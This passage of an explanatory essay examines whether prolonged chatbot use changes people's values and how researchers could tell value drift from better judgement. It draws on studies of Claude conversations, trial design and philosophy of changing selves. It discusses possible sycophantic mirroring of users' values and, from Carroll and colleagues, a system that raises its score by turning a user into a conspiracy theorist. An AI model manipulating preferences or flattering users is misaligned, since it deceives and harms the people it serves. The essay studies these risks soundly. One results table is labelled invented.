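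Users showed values in 64% of the conversations. Going by the published percentages, Claude supported those values in about two thirds of these conversations, reframed them in a tenth and resisted them in a twelfth. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users asked for harmful content. Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases when it supported the user's values, 15.3% when it reframed them and 1.2% when it strongly resisted them.

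The true overlap is probably larger, because the analysis counted users' values only when users stated them, but counted Claude's values even when Claude only implied them. Huang, Durmus and colleagues can't tell whether the mirroring is tact or sycophancy, and they didn't record who mentioned a value first. If a user and Claude both talk about independence, the user may have raised it first or picked it up from Claude.

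### Daily users who feel more capable

People who use chatbots every day often say they feel empowered by them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews at home or at work. The team, mostly from Google and a research firm, defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. Participants most often reported that AI had increased their agency. They felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, handle their emotions, deal with other people and, less often, cope with institutions.

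The chatbot's mistakes did little to discourage users. A business owner, called Rhonda in the study, relied on a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it failed her ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80% and helped her leave a religious cult.

People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude conversations, those with signs of vulnerability tended to have higher disempowerment potential. The people who feel they gain most may therefore be largely the same people whose conversations look most worrying to an outsider.

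Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may not be real. They recruited people who already used chatbots daily, so their sample leaves out anyone who tried one, felt worse and stopped. Many participants also had doubts. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb".

### How both judgements can be right

Agency concerns whether a person can achieve her aim, while authenticity concerns whether the aim is her own. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot whether she should put her career first, and it tells her that she deserves London. With its help she negotiates a higher salary and handles a hard conversation with her partner. She is right that she has become more capable, but an observer could also be right that she let the chatbot settle a question she would have answered differently herself. Both can be true in Sharma and colleagues' framework,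 where a person can act effectively on values that aren't her own.

The feeling of being free can also be mistaken, since someone could feel freer each week while making fewer of her own decisions. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes perceived autonomy, the sense of being free, from material autonomy, having real authority over a decision and being able to use it.

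But the observer may be wrong. A transcript of Angela asking what to do about her partner might look like surrender, when she had wanted to leave for years and needed someone to say it was reasonable. Inferring another person's values is hard even with far more material than one conversation. In the study behind *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and an LLM then predicted how they would answer Schwartz's values questionnaire. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that the LLM's answers correlated with theirs at about 0.58, and that 64% were within one point. The LLM overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. An observer with the same bias would be too quick to see a choice made out of duty to family as inauthentic.

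Asking the person afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. When participants in that study saw the AI's portrait of their values and the reasons it gave, some began to see themselves differently.

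## How to tell changed values from better judgement

A chatbot transcript doesn't record what the user wanted before the conversation, and what she says about herself afterwards may already reflect the chatbot's influence. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that when people are happy with a system that adapts to them, it becomes impossible to know whether the system has learned to serve them well or has changed them to suit what it offers.

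Researchers cannot tell changed values from better judgement using only the records that companies collect while people use a system. An experiment can do better, because researchers can measure people before they start using the system and decide at random who uses it. They still have to rule out several other explanations before calling a change value drift.

### Known odds, the same facts and a later test

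A study has to record beliefs as well as choices. Green and Chen measured beliefs in one group and choices in another, so they had to assume that both groups saw the same risk. Researchers could avoid that assumption by stating the risk. They could ask the nurse whether she would refuse a post with a 10% chance of ending within a year, then one with a 20% chance, and so on. The risk at which she starts to refuse is her threshold. Because the risk is stated, a chatbot can't change her threshold by correcting her estimate, though researchers should still ask what she thinks the risk is, in case she doesn't believe the stated figure.

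Her threshold could still change because she learns new facts. If the chatbot tells her that the hospital gives dismissed staff six months' pay, losing the job is less bad than she thought, and she can reasonably accept more risk. One comparison group therefore needs the same facts without the AI, so researchers could copy the facts from each chatbot conversation into a plain list for another participant. A second group should spend the same amount of time thinking about the choice without advice, because reflection alone can change priorities.

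Here are invented results from such a trial, showing the average threshold for refusing:

| Group | Before | Straight after | Six weeks later, new cases, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 20% | 32% | 28% |
| Same facts as a list | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| Time to think, no advice | 20% | 21% | 20% |

The chatbot group's threshold rises by 12 points at first, but the facts alone account for 4 of those points. Six weeks later, it is still 6 points above the threshold of the group that read the list. By the threshold formula, the list group now treats losing the job as about 3.5 times as bad as missing a good post, compared with about 2.6 times for the chatbot group.

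The final test takes place without AI because people may follow advice only to avoid blame or effort, and would then stop once the advice is gone. The delay gives temporary priorities time to fade. New cases are necessary because people may only remember a verdict or a rule, like the participants who kept repeating an AI's errors in the simulated diagnosis task. If the nurse talked to the chatbot about jobs, the new cases should include other jobs and, for example, a medical treatment and a house purchase. A change only in job choices would suggest a new risk weight for jobs, whereas a change across all three would suggest a new risk attitude. Where answers are right or wrong, as in diagnosis, researchers also need the false-alarm rate to separate skill from a readiness to say "sick".

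Researchers should randomise the factor whose effect they want to test, as Kirk and colleagues did with the AI's friendliness. Fang and colleagues randomised topics and voices but not time spent chatting, and Li and colleagues point out that the assigned topics and voices had no significant effects on the outcomes.

### Do people still read the questions the same way?

Even a lasting difference in questionnaire scores could be an error of measurement. A simple model of how someone answers a question about a value is:

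answer = *a* + *b* × strength of the value + noise

Here *a* is how high the person tends to answer this question regardless of how strongly they hold the value, and *b* is how much the answer depends on the strength of the value. Psychologists call it measurement invariance when *a* and *b* are the same across groups and over time. Without it, comparing average scores can be misleading.

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.8 and the nurse's value has a strength of 4, so she answers 4.2 on average. If a year with a chatbot raises *a* to 1.4, her average answer rises to 4.6, and a researcher who assumes invariance will conclude that her value has risen to 4.5 when it is still 4.

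This could easily happen with a question about how important it is to make one's own decisions. The nurse might have thought of standing up to a parent or a manager before she used a chatbot, and of deciding without AI afterwards. Health researchers call such changes response shift, a term that covers new standards, meanings and priorities. For example, patients who live with an illness for years often come to use a different standard for "good health". In a study of AI, new standards or meanings would distort the results, but new priorities are what researchers want to find, so they can't simply remove response shift.

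A control group doesn't solve the problem either. It removes changes in interpretation that affect everyone, but not those that come from using AI.

If researchers ask three questions about each value and only one answer changes, people have probably started to read that question differently. This check is harder with Rahman and colleagues' shortened questionnaire, which had only one question per value each time. If all three answers change, researchers can ask about fictional people. For example, participants could read that Ana turned down a promotion to stay near her father, then rate how much she cares about her career. If chatbot users start to rate Ana differently but the control group doesn't, the chatbot users may be using the scale differently.

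Choices avoid part of this difficulty. A person who gives £5 of a £10 bonus to charity has given up £5, however she understands the word "benevolence". But choices also depend on habits, budgets and what else is on offer, so a study needs both choices and a questionnaire. If people's answers change but their choices don't, they may only have picked up the chatbot's vocabulary for describing themselves. A change in choices alone could be a habit, or a shift in values that people haven't noticed.

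### How many people, and for how long

A useful rule gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

This gives a study 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

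Researchers can reduce the number by measuring everyone beforehand and adjusting for the starting score. If that score has a correlation of *r* with the final one, they need only 1 − *r*² times as many people:

| Effect size *d* | People per group | With a baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 144 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 576 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for values over long periods. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation between consecutive surveys was 0.53, which would lower the 1,600 only to about 1,150.

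A longer study helps detect slow drift more than a bigger one does. If using a chatbot shifted a value by 0.02 standard deviations a month, the shift after a year would be 0.24, which is conventionally small. Without a baseline adjustment, a one-month study would need 40,000 people per group to detect the shift, a two-month study 10,000, and a one-year study about 280. Even this drift would be fast for a value, given that the conservation values of the German peace activists rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years.

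These figures assume that the drift is steady and that the groups really differ in their AI use. If 90% of the treatment group use a chatbot but 40% of the control group do too, a true effect of 0.2 will look like 0.1, and the study will need four times as many people. Dropout further raises the number of people needed and can bias the result.

Researchers should decide in advance which value they expect to change. If they run ten independent tests at the 5% level and no value has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Averages can also hide real changes. If half the users become more ambitious and the other half become less ambitious by the same amount, the average does not change. Li and colleagues warn that subgroup analysis can uncover such patterns but produces unreliable findings unless the study is designed for it.

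### Oxford's trial of prolonged use

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial that will follow people through several months of LLM use and compare different types of use. The project runs from January to December 2026. The trial will measure how participants perceive and judge other people, and what they expect of them. It will also test whether an LLM's apparent gender affects beliefs about men and women differently, and whether any of these changes make people more or less likely to help or harm others.

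The researchers suggest that other people may seem less capable or valuable beside a fast, knowledgeable LLM, and that some users may come to prefer its obliging manner. They also worry that chatbots with female voices could reinforce stereotypes about women.

Some of these outcomes are beliefs, and a participant who concludes that her colleagues are slower than an LLM may be right. If she also becomes less willing to help a colleague who needs help as much as before, she may have come to care less about other people's welfare. The helping and harming measures could therefore be the most informative about values, especially if participants also say how much good they think their help would do. The project's stated objectives don't include general values or risk attitude, so it probably won't settle whether months of LLM use change either.

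### Would the informed person endorse the change?

Suppose a trial shows that after a year with a chatbot, the nurse cares more about her career and will accept more risk for it. We still couldn't determine from the trial whether that is an improvement, however large the sample.

One influential answer comes from the debate about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, gives the aim as making people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells out what this test requires. Applied to a change in values, the argument runs as follows:

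1. The nurse has the final say on whether her own life has gone better.
2. Her verdict at any moment can go wrong because she lacks facts, is in a hurry or reasons badly.
3. The verdict that counts is therefore the one she would give with all the relevant facts, enough time and no errors of reasoning.
4. If she would then endorse her new values and the way she acquired them, nobody else is entitled to overrule her.

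Such a change is therefore acceptable. The fourth premise covers how she acquired the values because, as Pettigrew notes, people can be glad of a result and still object to being steered, and some would rather make their own mistakes.

The third premise is less neutral than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. Pettigrew considers a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares so little about her retired self that she prefers to keep the £60. The corrected version of her would welcome a nudge to pay more if that is irrational, but not if it is just her preference. Philosophers and economists also disagree about which kinds of caution are irrational, so we can't use the test to judge a change in risk attitude without first taking a side. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that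 calm reflection isn't neutral either, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

A more basic objection is that the change itself may produce the endorsement. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man prefers to stay childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad. More facts and time won't alter his verdict, because he isn't mistaken about anything. Similarly, the nurse would judge her year with the chatbot by the priorities it gave her.

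### Asking both the earlier and the later self

Pettigrew uses a second example to argue that simply requiring approval both before and after the change does not solve the problem. A man slightly prefers parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent makes him value his whole life far less. Before adopting, he rates a parent's life at 128 and a childless one at 120. Afterwards, he rates them at 12 and 8. He would approve of adopting both times, but by his own ratings he would have been much better off childless, with a life he rated at 120 instead of 12.

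Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. Each possible life gets a weighted average of the values that the selves living it would give it. In his illustration, the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter:

value of a life = ¾ × its value to the present self + ¼ × its value to the future self

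| | Parent's life, before | Parent's life, after | Weighted value of parent's life | Weighted value of childless life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Becomes an unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

Pettigrew calls a nudge legitimate if such weighted values favour it both before and after the nudge. The nudge to adopt a child is therefore legitimate for the happy parent but not for the unhappy one.

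Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory leaves too open how much weight people should give to their selves at different times, so it can't guide anyone. Pettigrew's character Fernando can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, but knows he will later prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values, partly because people may give more weight to selves who resemble their present one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, although her later values seem better.

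At least in the parenthood examples, the exact weights hardly matter. Adopting is the better choice for the happy parent if his future self gets more than about 3% of the weight, and the worse choice for the unhappy parent if his future self gets more than about 7%. Burri also doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

But the 3% figure raises a different problem when AI causes the change, because a system could pass the test just by making someone enthusiastic enough about a new way of life. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. This exception would protect the nurse from a chatbot that made her cruel, but not from one that made her happily obsessed with job titles.

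### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul questions whether the informed person can exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes their core preferences. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People have to choose before they know what parenthood is like, and by the time they know, their core preferences have changed.

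Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for such choices, because people may be happy whichever option they choose. The nurse might be glad of her decision whether she moves to London or stays in Leeds.

The best reply is that people can learn how a life tends to turn out without knowing what it is like. The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. The nurse can likewise ask colleagues who moved how it turned out. Paul answers that a choice based on other people's verdicts isn't authentically her own. That is a drawback, but people accept it whenever they rely on others for experience they lack.

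Paul also objects that Pettigrew's theory treats future selves like other people and assumes that a person's satisfaction before and after a change can be placed on one scale. The second objection is a particular problem for the sums above, which compare 128 after adoption with 8 before it. In Pettigrew's defence, according to the encyclopedia, it is widely agreed that future preferences can't matter at all without some such comparison.

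Most of the changes measured in AI studies are far too small to be transformative. The nurse, for example, can imagine caring slightly more about her career. But small changes can add up. In the encyclopedia's example of love, a first coffee or dinner doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together the couple have changed in ways they could not have imagined at the start. If the nurse reviewed her values every month, she might approve of each small change because the values she used to judge it had shifted slightly too. She should also compare her current values with what she wrote at the beginning.

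### Whose preferences should an AI serve?

Designers face the same question when they choose a goal for an AI system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the usual mathematical model, in which a system picks actions to maximise a total score. They let the scoring rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can change:

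total = sum over time of *R*θ(situation, action, next situation)

The symbol θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Designers have to choose whose θ does the scoring.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further dose at +100. After three doses the total is already +100. The table sets out five of the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare:

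| Who scores the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if the final person approves |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person as he would have become without the system | The system can't help him to improve beyond that |
| Every version of the person he could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

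An AI system can influence a person harmfully even when it relies on their original wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that based its advice on his original ambition would encourage him to continue and keep him miserable. AI systems could also prevent good changes in what people value. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor block legitimate ones.

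The final row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A system passes if every version of the person would consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This avoids having to decide which version is right, but any one version's objection is enough to fail the system. For example, a therapy chatbot could fail because the patient, when least healthy, would object to getting better.

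Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's scores could be the same in a case where the influence seems welcome, such as if he had resisted exercise classes and then come to love them. So we can't tell from the model alone whether the change was legitimate.

The best reply is that the two stories differ in how Bob changed. He might have learned to like exercise by trying it, whereas the conspiracy videos deceived him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rules can't directly express what people think about changes in their own preferences. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of what helping means.

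People have preferences about what they want, such as a wish to be rid of a prejudice, and about how their wants should form. Many would accept learning and deliberate practice but reject hidden techniques or induced addiction. Franklin and colleagues consider such attitudes essential, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommender systems should learn and respect them. But a system that can change what people want may also change which kinds of influence they mind, so the original objection applies to these attitudes too.

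A record of what people wanted before they used the system would weaken that objection. At the start of a long trial, researchers could ask participants which changes in themselves they would welcome and by what means. At the end, they could show participants how their answers had changed and what the chatbot had told them. There is good reason to call a change an improvement if the participant wanted it beforehand and still approves after learning how it came about. Failing this test wouldn't prove that a change was bad, because a nurse who came to care more about her patients might never have thought to ask for that.
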